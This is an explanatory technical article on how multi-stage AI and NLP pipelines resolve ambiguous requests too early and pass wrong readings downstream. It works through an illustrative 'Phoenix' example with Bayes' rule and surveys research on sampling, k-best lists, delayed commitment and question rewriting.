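# When an AI pipeline settles an ambiguous request too early: how a wrong reading passes from stage to stage

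## How a staged system settles what a request means

Many AI systems that answer questions or carry out instructions work in stages. Each stage takes an input, does one job and passes on its output. One stage turns the user's words into something cleaner or more structured, and later stages work from that version. Search assistants, customer-service bots, database front ends and coding agents often work this way, as did the sentence-analysis software of the 2000s. The point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input is an interface.

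The arrangement works poorly when a request is ambiguous, meaning that it has two or more plausible readings. *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025) sorts ambiguity into three types. In syntactic ambiguity, the grammar allows two structures, as in "I saw the man with a telescope." In semantic ambiguity, a word or phrase has more than one sense. In contextual ambiguity, the user has left out a detail, as in "When did he land on the moon?" from a user who has not mentioned anyone.

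### One question, three stages

Suppose an employee types "How did Phoenix do last quarter?" into a company's internal assistant. The company has an office in Phoenix and a project code-named Phoenix. The first stage, a rewriter, turns the question into one that makes sense on its own. A search step then looks for documents, and an answer writer composes the reply from the rewritten question and the search results.

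Some systems first rewrite the request, replacing the user's words with a fuller or clearer version. Others start with intent classification, which assigns the request to one of a fixed list of purposes, or with decomposition, which splits it into sub-questions or sub-tasks. Any of these steps can settle an ambiguity before later stages begin.

Suppose the rewriter, based on the wording and the chat so far, gives the office a probability of 0.55 and the project 0.45 (the numbers are illustrative). It outputs only "How did the Phoenix office perform last quarter?" This is the commitment, the step at which a system keeps one reading and drops the others. Passing on only the top-scoring output, without alternatives or probabilities, is one-best passing. The next stage receives neither the project reading nor any indication that the choice was close.

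Now the search runs. It turns up a notice that the Phoenix office closed last year, no quarterly figures for it, and several recent documents about the project. People rarely ask how a closed office did last quarter. Say that results like these have probability 0.1 if the user meant the office and 0.8 if the user meant the project. Bayes' rule weights each reading's earlier probability by how well that reading predicts the new evidence:

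P(project | results) = (0.45 × 0.8) / (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.415 ≈ 0.87

The project was at first slightly less likely than the office and is now much more likely, but the answer writer never receives it as a possible reading. Its input includes only the office, which gives the project a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise that probability, because 0 × 0.8 is still 0. The answer will probably be an accurate paragraph about a closed office. Checking each stage separately would reveal few problems, because the rewriter chose the reading that was more likely at the time, the search returned documents about Phoenix, and the answer agrees with them.

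If this system commits to a reading before the search, it is right on 55% of such questions. If it kept both readings until the results came in, it would choose the project when it got results of this kind and the office otherwise, and would be right with probability 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.855. This assumes the search is broad enough to return the same documents either way, which favors the system that waits.

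The employee may have no way to spot the mistake. Tanjim and colleagues compare rewriting the question with answering every plausible reading in one long reply and with asking the user a clarifying question. Rewriting can handle all three groups of ambiguity without interrupting the user. However, it is the only one of the three approaches they rate as high-risk, because users do not normally see the rewritten question and a wrong assumption affects every later stage. Clarifying questions are safe, but too many annoy users. A system must detect ambiguity before it can choose sensibly between these approaches, and Tanjim and colleagues report poor detection results, including a score of 0.57 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. That score came from LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, which is several generations old, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

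### What a message can carry

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, puts a ceiling on what a later stage can work out. Let U be what the user meant, C everything the rewriter had to go on, and M the message it passes on. If M depends on U only through C, then

I(U; C) ≥ I(U; M)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words: a stage that sees only a message knows no more about the user's meaning than the message holds, and the message holds no more than the context behind it. The two sides are equal only if the message preserves everything in the context that bears on the meaning.

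Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to chains of language models and add a version for error rates. Someone who holds the full context could write the same message and then use any method of guessing the answer from it. So the lowest achievable error rate with the full context is never higher than the lowest achievable with the message alone.

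The word "achievable" matters because real models do not make perfect use of a long context. Tran and Kiela show that when a single model uses its context badly enough, the inequality no longer guarantees it an advantage over a chain working from good summaries. Their tests used questions that need several facts and gave each system an equal budget of reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models process). A single model was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, but its margins were small. At 500 tokens it averaged 39.0% correct across models and datasets, against 37.6% for a sequential chain. At 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the chain led 36.4% to 29.0%.

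The ceiling also depends on the chain being closed, with each stage receiving nothing except the previous stage's output. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) sets out what happens when a later step gets an additional source A. In the notation above,

I(U; (M, A)) ≥ I(U; M)

and the left side is strictly larger whenever A carries something about the meaning that M lacks. The Phoenix search results are such a source, since they come from the company's files and hold information that the rewriter never had. The user's original words are another, if the system shows them to a later stage beside the previous stage's output, a practice with the name re-grounding. Information lost at one interface can therefore come back at a later one.

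### When a later stage can recover

The Phoenix answer writer had the decisive evidence in its input but no reading of "Phoenix" as a project to apply it to. To recover from a wrong reading, a later stage must detect a mismatch, still be able to find the other reading, and be allowed to act on it. An answer writer might flag a question about a closed office as odd, and if its input included the original question, it could detect that "Phoenix" was ambiguous. But if its instructions permit it only to answer the rewritten question, it can neither search again nor ask the employee.

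Even strong current models seem to be weak at noticing earlier errors. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, extend a piece of software through a series of requests, building on their own earlier code. Hidden tests grade every step, and the agents are not shown the results. In 94.9% of the steps that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. In the 50 steps where it did notice, it repaired the error 34 times. These are coding errors of all kinds, and few of them may involve an ambiguous request, so the percentages do not transfer directly to the Phoenix case. They do suggest that agents can fail to notice an error far more often than they fail to repair one they have noticed.

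The agents' own tests were a poor predictor of the hidden test results. Of the steps that ended with the agent's tests passing, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all steps. *FeatureArc* examined 239 steps that did not follow a failed step and in which the agent's tests covered every stated criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. Faulty logic or a misread specification explained 54.4% of these failures. If an agent bases its tests on a misreading, code that follows the same misreading will pass them.

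Two 2026 papers by Bu, Peng and colleagues address the other two conditions. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* found that an inspecting stage helped only when it could see the original problem. *The Decomposition Tax* found that stages told only to write out a calculation usually lost more than stages free to reason again.

### Wrong readings, missing details and mixed readings

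The office answer is a case of committing to the wrong reading. A system can also choose the right reading but pass it through a lossy interface, one that leaves out information needed later. Suppose the employee asks how the Phoenix project did last quarter, leaving out the one-off grant, and the rewriter produces "Phoenix project results last quarter". The query refers to the right Phoenix but omits the exclusion, so the total will be too high.

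Stages can also produce an error together that none of them makes alone. Suppose the rewriter passes on "last quarter" unchanged. The search step uses the calendar and fetches figures for July to September, while the answer writer uses the company's financial year and labels them August to October. Either reading would work if both stages used it, but the joint interpretation, meaning the combined result of all the stages' choices, matches nothing the employee could have meant.

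*Show Me the Answer* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid a hazard of this kind. The system finds items on dashboards, which are screens that show many charts at once. Given the request "Find the highest bar in the top-right bar chart", its first stage locates the chart and crops the image to it. If the second stage received the full request, it might look in the top-right corner of the cropped image. The system therefore splits the request beforehand and gives the second stage only "Find the highest bar in the chart". Omitting "top-right" is safe here because the image has already been cropped to that chart.

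These failures need different repairs. Passing on probabilities or sampling several readings can preserve a reading that would otherwise be discarded, but cannot restore a missing exclusion. Re-grounding would restore the exclusion, but it would not settle what "last quarter" means, because both stages already had those words and needed a shared definition. Mixed readings also make it harder to work out which stage caused a wrong final result, a task called error attribution, because someone who checks one stage at a time may find no error in any of them.

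### Why stage accuracies do not simply multiply

People often estimate a pipeline's reliability by multiplying the accuracies of its stages. Three stages that are each right 90% of the time would give 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. In the general form given in *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a chain of L stages fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε_1)(1 − ε_2)…(1 − ε_L), where ε_l is the error rate of stage l. Anchan and Sen (2026) use a product of this kind as a first approximation in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, and state that it assumes steps fail independently and the task succeeds only if every step does.

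The *FeatureArc* agents break the first assumption. They passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success and 22.6% of steps that followed a failure. Some of that gap could arise because some tasks are hard at every step, but it stayed almost as wide, at 72.6% against 29.0%, when comparing results on the same step of the same task. When errors cluster like this, multiplying the success rates of the steps underestimates how reliable the whole chain is and greatly overestimates the chance of saving a request that has already gone wrong.

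The second assumption fails when a later stage reaches the right answer despite an earlier mistake. In the dashboard system, the first stage found the right chart for 92.06% of the test requests, and the second stage found the right item for 67.76% when given the correct crop. Multiplying these rates gives 62.4%, but the full system scored 66.82%. Across the validation and test requests, the first stage missed the chart 38 times, and the final answer was still right in 14 of those cases. Some of the misses were probably slight, because Zhang and colleagues count a chart as found only when the predicted and true boxes overlap by more than a set amount, and a crop that falls short can still contain the right bar.

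Both effects appear in a formula that Anchan and Sen give for a checker. Let e be the chance that a step fails, q the chance that the checker catches a failure, ρ the chance that the checker shares the cause of the failure, and r the chance that a second attempt fails too. The effective catch rate is q′ = q(1 − ρ), and the chance of failure that remains is

e(1 − q′) + e·q′·r

With e and r at 10% and q at 80%, an independent checker cuts failures from 10% to 2.8%. If the checker shares the cause half the time, 6.4% remain. If it always shares the cause, all 10% remain, and a checker that receives only the rewritten Phoenix question is close to this last case. *Cognitive Cells* makes the more hopeful claim that correcting stages at regular intervals can keep errors bounded in a chain of any length. It sets a similar condition, that each correcting stage must make fewer errors than have built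 up since the previous one.

### Why builders split interpretation at all

One reason to make the rewriter a separate stage is reuse. A rewriter that produces self-contained questions works with any ordinary search engine, so a company can replace the search engine without changing the rewriter.

Another reason to use stages is to reduce the number of tokens each request takes. *Classifier-Augmented Generation for Structured Workflow Prediction* (2025) describes a tool that turns plain-language requests into data-processing workflows built from 142 kinds of block. A single prompt that presented all 142, with examples, took almost 14,000 tokens per request, and the models still sometimes missed relevant blocks. If an early stage narrows the list, the later prompt can be much shorter.

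Unlike a single call to a model, splitting also leaves intermediate results that people can inspect and steps they can time. Three annotators checked all the split requests in the dashboard system and found no errors, so its builders could rule out that step as the source of mistakes. They also timed each part and found that ranking the candidate charts took 988 of the 1,113 milliseconds that a request needed.

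The split version is sometimes much more accurate. Without its chart-finding stage, the dashboard system's accuracy fell from 66.82% to 26.17%. Anchan and Sen explain such gains by noting that a model's context grows as it works through a long task, and its error rate per step tends to rise. Handing over to a fresh call resets the context but loses some information. Splitting therefore improves accuracy once the growing context does more harm than the handover. They tested this on one small open model that had to keep the running balance of a ledger. From measurements of both effects, they predicted that splitting would be more accurate from about ten transactions onward, and it was at 20, 50 and 100. They ran nothing shorter than 20, so the crossover point remains a prediction.

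### Why a language model returns one reading

A rewriter doesn't have to pass on only one reading, but the interface often has room for only one sentence, and language models also tend to settle on one reading unprompted. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this tendency ambiguity collapse and proposes an explanation for it. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a model is given a term with several legitimate interpretations and settles on one, bypassing the deliberation and dispute through which people ordinarily work out what such a term means. The paper's examples are contested terms such as "hate speech" or "qualified". In one example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue for books containing "sex acts".

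They trace the collapse to several pressures. Training rewards a single confident interpretation and penalizes hedging. Organizations then use models as classifiers, in content moderation or hiring, where the surrounding system requires one label or one winner. Chat interfaces are built around a single question and a single answer. Prompts never specify everything, and the model fills the gaps with whatever was conventional in its training data. A model asked for a picture of "a woman in a kitchen", for example, has to choose her age, her clothes and the style of the room.

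Gur-Arieh and colleagues give a conceptual account and measure none of these pressures. They also exclude cases where one sense is clearly correct, which probably leaves out the Phoenix question, since the employee meant one particular thing. Still, none of the four pressures depends on a term being contested, and a rewriter that must output one question faces much the same demand as a moderation system that must output one label.

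*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing from probability. When a user leaves out a constraint, the model can't recover it from the conversation, so it falls back on the intent that its training makes most probable, roughly that of an average user. By this argument, a larger model only strengthens that default. The Phoenix rewriter's default is the office, at 0.55, and choosing it is reasonable for a system that has to answer at once, but the rewriter does harm by also discarding the 0.45 probability that the user meant something else.

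Some systems keep that kind of doubt and use it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation pipeline in which a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the pipeline marks the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy.

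## Sentence-analysis pipelines and the cost of passing on one best guess

In the 2000s, researchers working on sentence-analysis software tried running a later stage on several versions of its input and comparing the results. They also measured how much was lost when a stage passed on only its best guess, and described the problem mathematically. The ambiguous sentences were seldom requests, but the stages were simple and many gave explicit probabilities, so the losses are easier to trace than in a chain of language models.

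A typical pipeline had two main stages. A parser grouped the words of a sentence into phrases, producing a parse tree. A semantic role labeler then used the tree to work out who did what to whom. In "The luxury auto maker last year sold 1,214 cars in the U.S.", the labeler should mark the auto maker as the seller, the cars as the thing sold, "last year" as the time, and "in the U.S." as the place.

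Researchers had thousands of sentences with hand-made trees, so they could measure how much the parser's mistakes hurt the role labeler. They ran the labeler once on those trees and once on the parser's. Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, cite a system whose F-measure fell from 91.2 with the hand-made trees to 80.0 with the parser's. The F-measure combines precision, the share of the system's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that it finds. The score drops because the labeler attaches roles to phrases in the tree. If no phrase in the tree matches the seller, the labeler will almost certainly get the seller wrong.

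### Sampling and voting

Finkel and colleagues treated the whole pipeline as a Bayesian network, a set of uncertain quantities in which each depends on certain others. Here each stage's output is one quantity, and it depends on the outputs that the stage receives. With a parser and a role labeler, the probability of a set of roles is

P(roles | sentence) = Σ P(tree | sentence) × P(roles | tree, sentence)

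where the sum runs over all possible trees. One-best passing replaces this sum with a single term, the one for the parser's favorite tree. Computing the full sum directly is usually impractical, because the number of possible trees grows exponentially with the length of the sentence. Finkel and colleagues approximated it by sampling:

1. Draw a tree at random according to the parser's probabilities, so that a tree with probability 0.3 comes up in about 30% of draws.
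2. Give that tree to the next stage and draw its output at random in the same way.
3. Continue to the last stage and record only the final output.
4. Repeat the whole run many times and return the final output that came up most often.

Suppose a sentence has three readings, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first leads to answer x and the other two lead to answer y. A pipeline that passes on only the most likely reading returns x, but if the probabilities are accurate, y is right for 60% of such sentences. If the pipeline instead samples a reading on each run and returns the most common answer, it picks y about 85% of the time with 25 runs and about 98% with 101. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how many final answers are possible and how close their probabilities are, so a yes-or-no question needs few runs even if the sentence has millions of possible parse trees.

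Voting helps here because two less likely readings agree on the answer. It would not help with the Phoenix question, where the two readings lead to different answers and most runs would choose the office. The search results could not correct that choice either, because in this method a later stage's findings cannot change the probability of an earlier reading. Finkel and colleagues recognized this limitation and wanted a poor fit between a tree and its role labels to count against the tree, but they left that to future work.

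### Samples compared with k-best lists

A common alternative was to pass on a k-best list, which holds the k highest-scoring outputs of a stage. In the example above, a list of two would still give the wrong result, because it would hold x at 0.4 and y at only 0.3. Finkel and colleagues had several reasons to prefer samples:

- Lists can contain duplicates. Their parser could build the same tree in several ways, and its 50 best derivations contained only about half as many different trees.
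- Samples are more varied. On one test set, 50 samples led the system to consider about 25% more possible role labels than a 50-best list did.
- Lists get worse as pipelines get longer. If every stage keeps only k combinations, later stages gradually crowd out the first stage's alternatives, and after ten stages perhaps only one of them survives.
- Some stages take input from several others. A stage with three inputs and 50 options for each would have to try 125,000 combinations, whereas each sampled run uses just one.

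The two methods nevertheless did about equally well in the role-labeling tests. The tests used newspaper text similar to the parser's training material and sentences from the Brown corpus, which has more varied writing.

| F-measure, all roles | One-best | 50-best list | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text | 76.58 | 77.16 | 77.31 |
| Brown corpus | 63.38 | 64.69 | 64.64 |

This pipeline had only two stages, so the test could not show the advantages sampling should have in longer or branching pipelines. Both methods gained more on the Brown sentences, where the parser's first choice was less reliable. A gain of over one point was large for the field, since the top four systems in a 2005 competition had finished within a point of each other on the same sentences.

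The second task was to decide whether a passage of text supports a given statement. The pipeline marked names, parsed the text, and then made the decision. Sampling raised accuracy from 59.13% to 60.88% on 800 pairs of passages and statements. In half of the pairs, the passage supported the statement. The gain amounts to about 14 more correct pairs, so chance could explain part of it.

These gains are much smaller than the 11.2-point gap between hand-made and automatic trees in the system that Finkel and colleagues cite. The comparison is rough, because that system used a different parser. Still, sampling is limited to the parser's own probabilities, so if the parser gives the right tree almost no probability, that tree will rarely be sampled.

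### Passing on a probability with the reading

In an ordinary pipeline, a fact such as "this word is a plural noun" reaches the next stage as a 1 or a 0. In *Learning with Probabilistic Features for Improved Pipeline Models*, Bunescu (2008) replaced the 1 with the earlier stage's probability for that fact, both when training the later stage and when using it.

The full version of the method uses every possible part-of-speech tag, such as noun or verb, weighted by its probability. This takes a lot of computation because some of the parser's features depend on four tags at once, and 46 tags give about 4.5 million combinations. An approximate version raised the share of words that the parser attached correctly from 88.51% to 88.70%. The tagger was already right for 96.25% of words, so there was little to gain.

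For a second task, finding mentions of people, Bunescu used a version that needed less computation. It kept only the top-scoring tags and tree but attached a probability to each part. When the system relied on the tree, which was much less accurate than the tags, adding the probabilities raised its score from 74.38 to 76.78. When it could also use neighboring words, the gain was smaller, from 77.02 to 77.96. The later stage received only one reading and its probabilities, as if the Phoenix rewriter had passed on "the Phoenix office, probability 0.55". The probability does not bring back the project reading, but it lets a later stage give more weight to its other evidence.

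### Waiting until more text arrives

Kim, Barker and Porter (2010), in *Improving the Quality of Text Understanding by Delaying Ambiguity Resolution*, addressed the case where the deciding evidence comes later. They built a system that turns several texts on one topic into a graph of what they state. Such systems usually settled on one reading of each sentence before starting the next, but theirs kept the alternatives and used later sentences to choose between them.

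Storing every complete reading separately soon becomes impractical, since ten two-way ambiguities can combine in 1,024 ways. The system instead used a packed representation, which records each ambiguity where it occurs. The same ten ambiguities then need only twenty entries, plus links between choices that depend on each other.

One of their examples is "An engine ignites gasoline with its spark plug." The graph lists "engine" as a device with probability 0.7 and as a living entity with 0.3. It attaches "with its spark plug" to "gasoline" with probability 0.7 and to "ignites" with 0.3, so the wrong attachment has the higher probability. It also contains a candidate relation in which the engine is the agent of the igniting, which depends on the engine being a living entity.

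The system then reads "The engine's spark plug combusts gasoline", in which "engine" is clearly a device. It lines up the matching parts of the two graphs and adds their scores, which raises the device reading to 0.7 + 1 = 1.7 and leaves the living entity at 0.3. The prototype discards an option that scores less than a third of the highest score. After the first sentence that threshold was about 0.23, so the living entity was kept. The threshold is now about 0.57, so the system drops the living entity and the agent relation that depended on it. The second sentence also presents the spark plug as the instrument of burning, which raises the score for attaching it to "ignites".

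Kim and colleagues compared their prototype with a baseline that committed after every sentence. They tested both on ten texts, 37 sentences in total, in which volunteers had rewritten a short text about the heart and blood in their own words. After one sentence the two systems were identical by design. As the systems read more sentences, the prototype's interpretations became more accurate than the baseline's, by 10% according to a companion paper, *Building an end-to-end text reading system based on a packed representation* (2010). After all 37 sentences, the prototype still had the correct type among its options for 91% of the items in its graph, while the baseline had kept it for 76%. For relations between items, the figures were 88% and 74%. The prototype's graph stayed much closer in size to the baseline's than to a graph with no merging or pruning.

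The test conditions favored waiting to choose a reading. Wherever the parser's tree was wrong, Kim and colleagues added the correct alternative by hand and gave it a low score, and the software to produce packed trees automatically was still unfinished. The test therefore measures how well later text can help recover a correct reading that is still available, and a real parser might have lost some of those readings. The test also used ten rewrites of one text, which repeat the same facts far more often than most documents would. In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues raised and lowered the scores of the correct readings. When the correct readings already scored highest, the baseline did almost as well as waiting, because committing early did little harm.

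### Letting the answer choose the reading

*Exploiting Paraphrases and Deferred Sense Commitment to Interpret Questions more Reliably* (Clark and Harrison, 2010) draws its evidence from a knowledge base, a store of biology facts in formal logic. Clark and Harrison's original pipeline fixed the sense of each word and the relations between words before it looked anything up. In the question "Do ribosomes synthesize proteins in the cytoplasm?", it read "in" as "is inside". The knowledge base recorded the cytoplasm as the site of the synthesis, so the pipeline failed to find the correct answer, "yes".

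The revised system left such choices open while it searched for an answer and accepted a reading that the knowledge base could prove. Clark and Harrison justify this with a "benevolent user assumption", which is that the user meant the reading that makes sense given the known facts. They tested the system on 141 yes-or-no questions adapted from a school biology exam. Accuracy was 72% for the original pipeline, 76% with delayed choices, and 84% when the system could also try paraphrases from a large database.

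Answering "no" to everything would have scored 67%, so the 47 questions whose answer was yes are more informative. The original pipeline answered 8 of them correctly, delaying the choices raised this to 13, and adding paraphrases raised it to 25. The method risks proving something the user never asked, which happened once when a bad paraphrase turned "Do peroxisomes make proteins?" into a question about whether peroxisomes are made from proteins. Delaying the choices without adding paraphrases produced no false yes answers.

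The system still chose a single parse tree before the search began, and a wrong tree caused some of the remaining failures. Later systems that turn questions into database queries apply a similar idea when they pass several readings to the component that writes the query.

### When a later stage is a poor judge of readings

Both of these systems checked readings against outside information. An earlier attempt to let the second stage of a pipeline choose between the first stage's readings had failed. In *Joint Parsing and Semantic Role Labeling* (2005), Sutton and McCallum ran a role labeler on a list of parse trees for each sentence, 176 on average, and chose the tree with the best combined score from the parser and the labeler. This should work if the labeler gives higher scores to good trees than to bad ones.

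| How the tree was chosen | F-measure for roles |
|---|---|
| Hand-made tree | 77.1 |
| Best tree on the list for role labeling, chosen with the correct roles known | 74.2 |
| Parser's first choice | 63.9 |
| Trained selector | 63.6 |
| Parser and labeler scores, weighted equally | 56.9 |

Always choosing the best tree from the lists would have closed 10.3 points of the 13.2-point gap between the parser's first choice and the hand-made trees. But no weighting of the parser's and labeler's scores did better than using the parser's score alone, and giving the labeler's score more weight made the results worse.

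The labeler was often most confident about bad trees. A bad tree contains many groups of words that are obviously not phrases, and the labeler gave a probability near 1 that each of these had no role. This made its probability for the whole tree high, even when it had missed real roles. When the labeler alone chose the tree, the system found only 55% of the phrases that have a role, compared with 71% when the parser alone chose.

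The trained selector was meant to correct this by using the full set of roles in a sentence, for instance by checking whether an important one was missing. It did no better than the parser's first choice. However, it was trained on only part of the training data and chose from only the top 25 trees, and Sutton and McCallum considered the results too preliminary for firm conclusions. They suggested summing the probabilities over all the trees instead of choosing one, which Finkel and colleagues did approximately a year later. Sutton and McCallum's own first attempts at this had also done poorly, because the sum required a model for assigning roles that did not depend on any one tree, and theirs was not good enough.

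The failure shows a limit on using confidence to recover from a wrong reading. The search results in the Phoenix example were evidence about the reading itself, but the labeler's score measured only its confidence in its output once it had accepted a reading. An answer writer can likewise assign high confidence to a paragraph about the closed office even if the employee meant the project.

### When an imperfect stage helps

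An early stage can make many mistakes and still be worth having. *Cascaded Grammatical Relation Assignment* (Buchholz, Veenstra and Daelemans, 1999) tested a pipeline that finds relations such as subject and object between verbs and other words, adding the earlier stages one at a time. With only words and part-of-speech tags, the final stage had an F-measure of 49.1. Grouping words into noun phrases raised it to 60.4, and with all the earlier stages it reached 71.2.

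Some of those stages were rather inaccurate. The one that labeled phrases as expressing time, place or manner had an F-measure of only 73.5, yet adding it raised the score for phrases of time from 48.3 to 63.3. Grouping also cut the number of word pairs the final stage had to judge from about 350,000 to about 149,000. With perfect output from the earlier stages, the final score would have been 83.5. The earlier stages' errors therefore lowered the score by 12.3 points, but including those stages raised it by 22.1.

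The final stage in this pipeline still received the verb and the main word of most phrases, so the new labels mostly supplemented the words rather than replacing them. The labels helped often enough to outweigh their errors. A recent study measured the same trade-off word by word and found that the benefits and harms were almost exactly equal.

*A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation* (Shimoji, 2026) describes a pipeline that uses about an hour of recorded speech in Irabu, an endangered language of the southern Ryukyu Islands in Japan. One stage tags each word or part of a word with its part of speech. The next assigns it a gloss, a label for its grammatical function. The tags matter because some forms are highly ambiguous. The particle "ga", for example, has six possible glosses, including subject marker, possessive and question marker.

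The glossing stage was right for 93.7% of 405 test items when a person supplied correct tags, and for 89.3% when it had no tags. With the automatic tagger's output it was right for 89.7%, so nearly all the benefit of correct tags disappeared. Shimoji then separated the items the tagger had tagged correctly from those it had tagged wrongly.

| Accuracy of the glosses | Automatic tag | No tag | Correct tag |
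|---|---|---|---|
| 371 items the tagger got right | 0.960 | 0.930 | 0.963 |
| 34 items the tagger got wrong | 0.218 | 0.494 | 0.653 |

The 34 mistagged items were already hard, with an accuracy of only 0.494 without tags. Wrong tags lowered that by almost 28 percentage points, to less than half, while correct tags raised accuracy on the other items by about 3 points. Weighted by the size of the two groups, this is a gain of 2.72 points and a loss of 2.32, for a net improvement of 0.40. On these figures, a tagger has to tag about 90% of the test items correctly before its tags improve overall accuracy, and this one tagged 91.6% correctly.

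The evidence for the harm is thin. It comes from 34 items in one language, so 0.218 and 0.494 correspond to about 7 and 17 correct glosses. The figures are averages over five training runs, but every run used the same 34 items, so the size of the effect could easily differ in another sample.

Shimoji attributes this to the glossing stage's training, which used only correct tags, so the stage never learned to allow for wrong ones. Two of the proposed remedies are to include wrong tags in its training and to pass on the tagger's probabilities, much as Bunescu did, but Shimoji has tested neither. The project's annotation tool instead relies on a person to correct the tags, then predicts the glosses again from the corrected tags.

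## Rewriting follow-up questions before answering them

People leave a lot out when they ask follow-up questions. After hearing that Friedrich Miescher discovered DNA, someone may ask just "When?", and a search engine can't find the answer from that word alone. Many question-answering systems therefore start with a rewriter, which uses the conversation to produce a full question, such as "When was DNA discovered?" This is one-best passing, as in the sentence-analysis pipelines, except that the stages exchange ordinary sentences, usually without a probability.

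*Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering* (Vakulenko, Tu and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as turning a question Q, asked during a conversation, into a question Q′ that means the same as Q in that conversation and has the same correct answer. Some follow-ups contain a pronoun, as in "What is its GDP?" after a question about the city of Xi'an. Others, like "When?", leave words out, and software that matches pronouns to names can't help with those. The definition assumes that Q has one meaning in context. If the conversation leaves two readings open, no single Q′ is equivalent to Q, but the rewriter still has to output one.

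A separate rewriter is reusable and easy to inspect, and it lets a system send an outside service a short question instead of the whole conversation.

### What a single rewrite leaves out

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency*, write the pipeline as an approximation:

P(a | d, q, H) ≈ P_rewrite(q̃ | q, H) × P_answer(a | d, q̃)

Here a is the answer, d the document that contains it, q the user's question, H the conversation so far and q̃ the rewritten question. The exact probability would be a sum over every possible rewrite:

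P(a | d, q, H) = Σ P(q̃ | d, q, H) × P(a | d, q̃, q, H)

As with parse trees, the approximation keeps only one term of this sum. It also removes the document from the first factor, so the document can't affect the choice of rewrite. Finally, it removes q and H from the second factor, so the answering stage can't compare the rewrite with what the user typed.

The rewriter's uncertainty doesn't change which answer the pipeline chooses. Suppose the rewriter gives its chosen rewrite a probability of 0.55, and the answering stage gives its best answer 0.9. The product is 0.495, but the 0.55 multiplies every candidate answer's probability equally, so the same answer ranks first as if the rewriter had been certain.

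### Which stage caused the error

A later paper, *A Wrong Answer or a Wrong Question?* (Vakulenko, Longpre and colleagues, 2020), measured how often the rewriter caused the error. It gave the same answering stage three versions of each question: the user's original, the rewriter's version and a version rewritten by a person. It attributed an error to the rewriter if the human version succeeded and the machine version failed, and to the answering stage if even the human version failed.

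They did this for two tasks. In passage retrieval, the system searched about 38 million passages, and it succeeded if the top result was relevant. In reading comprehension, it received a passage from a Wikipedia article and had to mark exactly the words that answered the question. Their counts give these success rates:

| Version of the question | Passage retrieval, 173 questions | Reading comprehension, 5,571 questions |
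|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.8% | 41.8% |
| Machine rewrite | 60.7% | 43.4% |
| Human rewrite | 70.5% | 45.4% |

Rewriting almost doubled the success rate in retrieval, but the pipeline still failed on 68 of the 173 questions. In 19 of these, only the human rewrite succeeded, so under this method 28% of the pipeline's errors count as rewriting errors. In the other 49, the original question, the pipeline's rewrite and the human rewrite all failed. Because the original wording failed in all 68 cases, a later stage could not have corrected any of them by searching again with the user's exact words alone. It would have needed the conversation as well.

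Not all of the 19 cases are misreadings. For example, the rewriter could not produce apostrophes, and Vakulenko and colleagues found many cases where this alone led to a wrong answer. The search stage was also very sensitive to wording. Replacing "they" with "the Hamilton Electors" in "Who are the Hamilton Electors and what were they trying to do?" did not change the meaning, but only a third of the top 1,000 passages stayed the same.

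The method can also miss the rewriter's mistakes. If the rewriter misread one of the 49 questions that failed in every version, the method still attributes the failure to the answering stage. The count also depends on the definition of success. The number of errors attributed to the rewriter falls from 19 to 11 if one relevant passage anywhere in the top three results is enough.

Errors could also pass from one question to the next, because the rewriter received its own earlier rewrites as the conversation history. A misreading of the third question, for example, could affect its rewrite of the fourth.

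### Right answers to incomplete questions

In reading comprehension, the answering stage got 272 questions, about 5% of the total, right with the human rewrite but wrong with the machine rewrite. It often did just as well without a rewrite, so this low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the rewriter was very good. Of the 2,196 questions that the human annotators had changed and that the answering stage got right in the human version, it also got 77% right when given only the original, incomplete question. The equivalent figure for retrieval was 21%.

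Vakulenko and colleagues suspect that the answering model had learned shortcuts, such as where in an article the answer tends to be. A model that relies on such a pattern can answer correctly without interpreting the question. A wrong rewrite then does little harm, and the test overstates how well the rewriter works.

Some of these cases may be sensible guesses. A short passage limits what a question can mean, and a person who read a paragraph about Miescher's discovery could probably also guess what "When?" referred to. The counts don't distinguish such guesses from shortcuts. Either way, a system that searches millions of passages gets much less help from the source text, so the low error rate in reading comprehension is a poor guide to how well a rewriter will perform in search.

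### When the human rewrite is a poor standard

This method of error attribution assumes that the human rewrite is correct. In one test conversation, the user asked "What about environmental factors?" The annotator added "during the Bronze Age collapse", while the rewriter produced "What about environmental factors that lead to led to a breakdown of trade". The machine version is ungrammatical, but it retrieved a relevant passage and the human version did not.

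Vakulenko and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the search stage. But the annotator and the rewriter used different parts of the conversation to complete the question, and both choices may have been reasonable. A comparison with one human rewrite can't show that a question had two plausible readings.

The human rewrite failed where another version succeeded in only two cases for retrieval, but in 341 for reading comprehension, more than the 272 errors that the method attributes to the rewriter. If differences in wording can make a correct human rewrite fail this often, they probably explain some of those 272 errors too.

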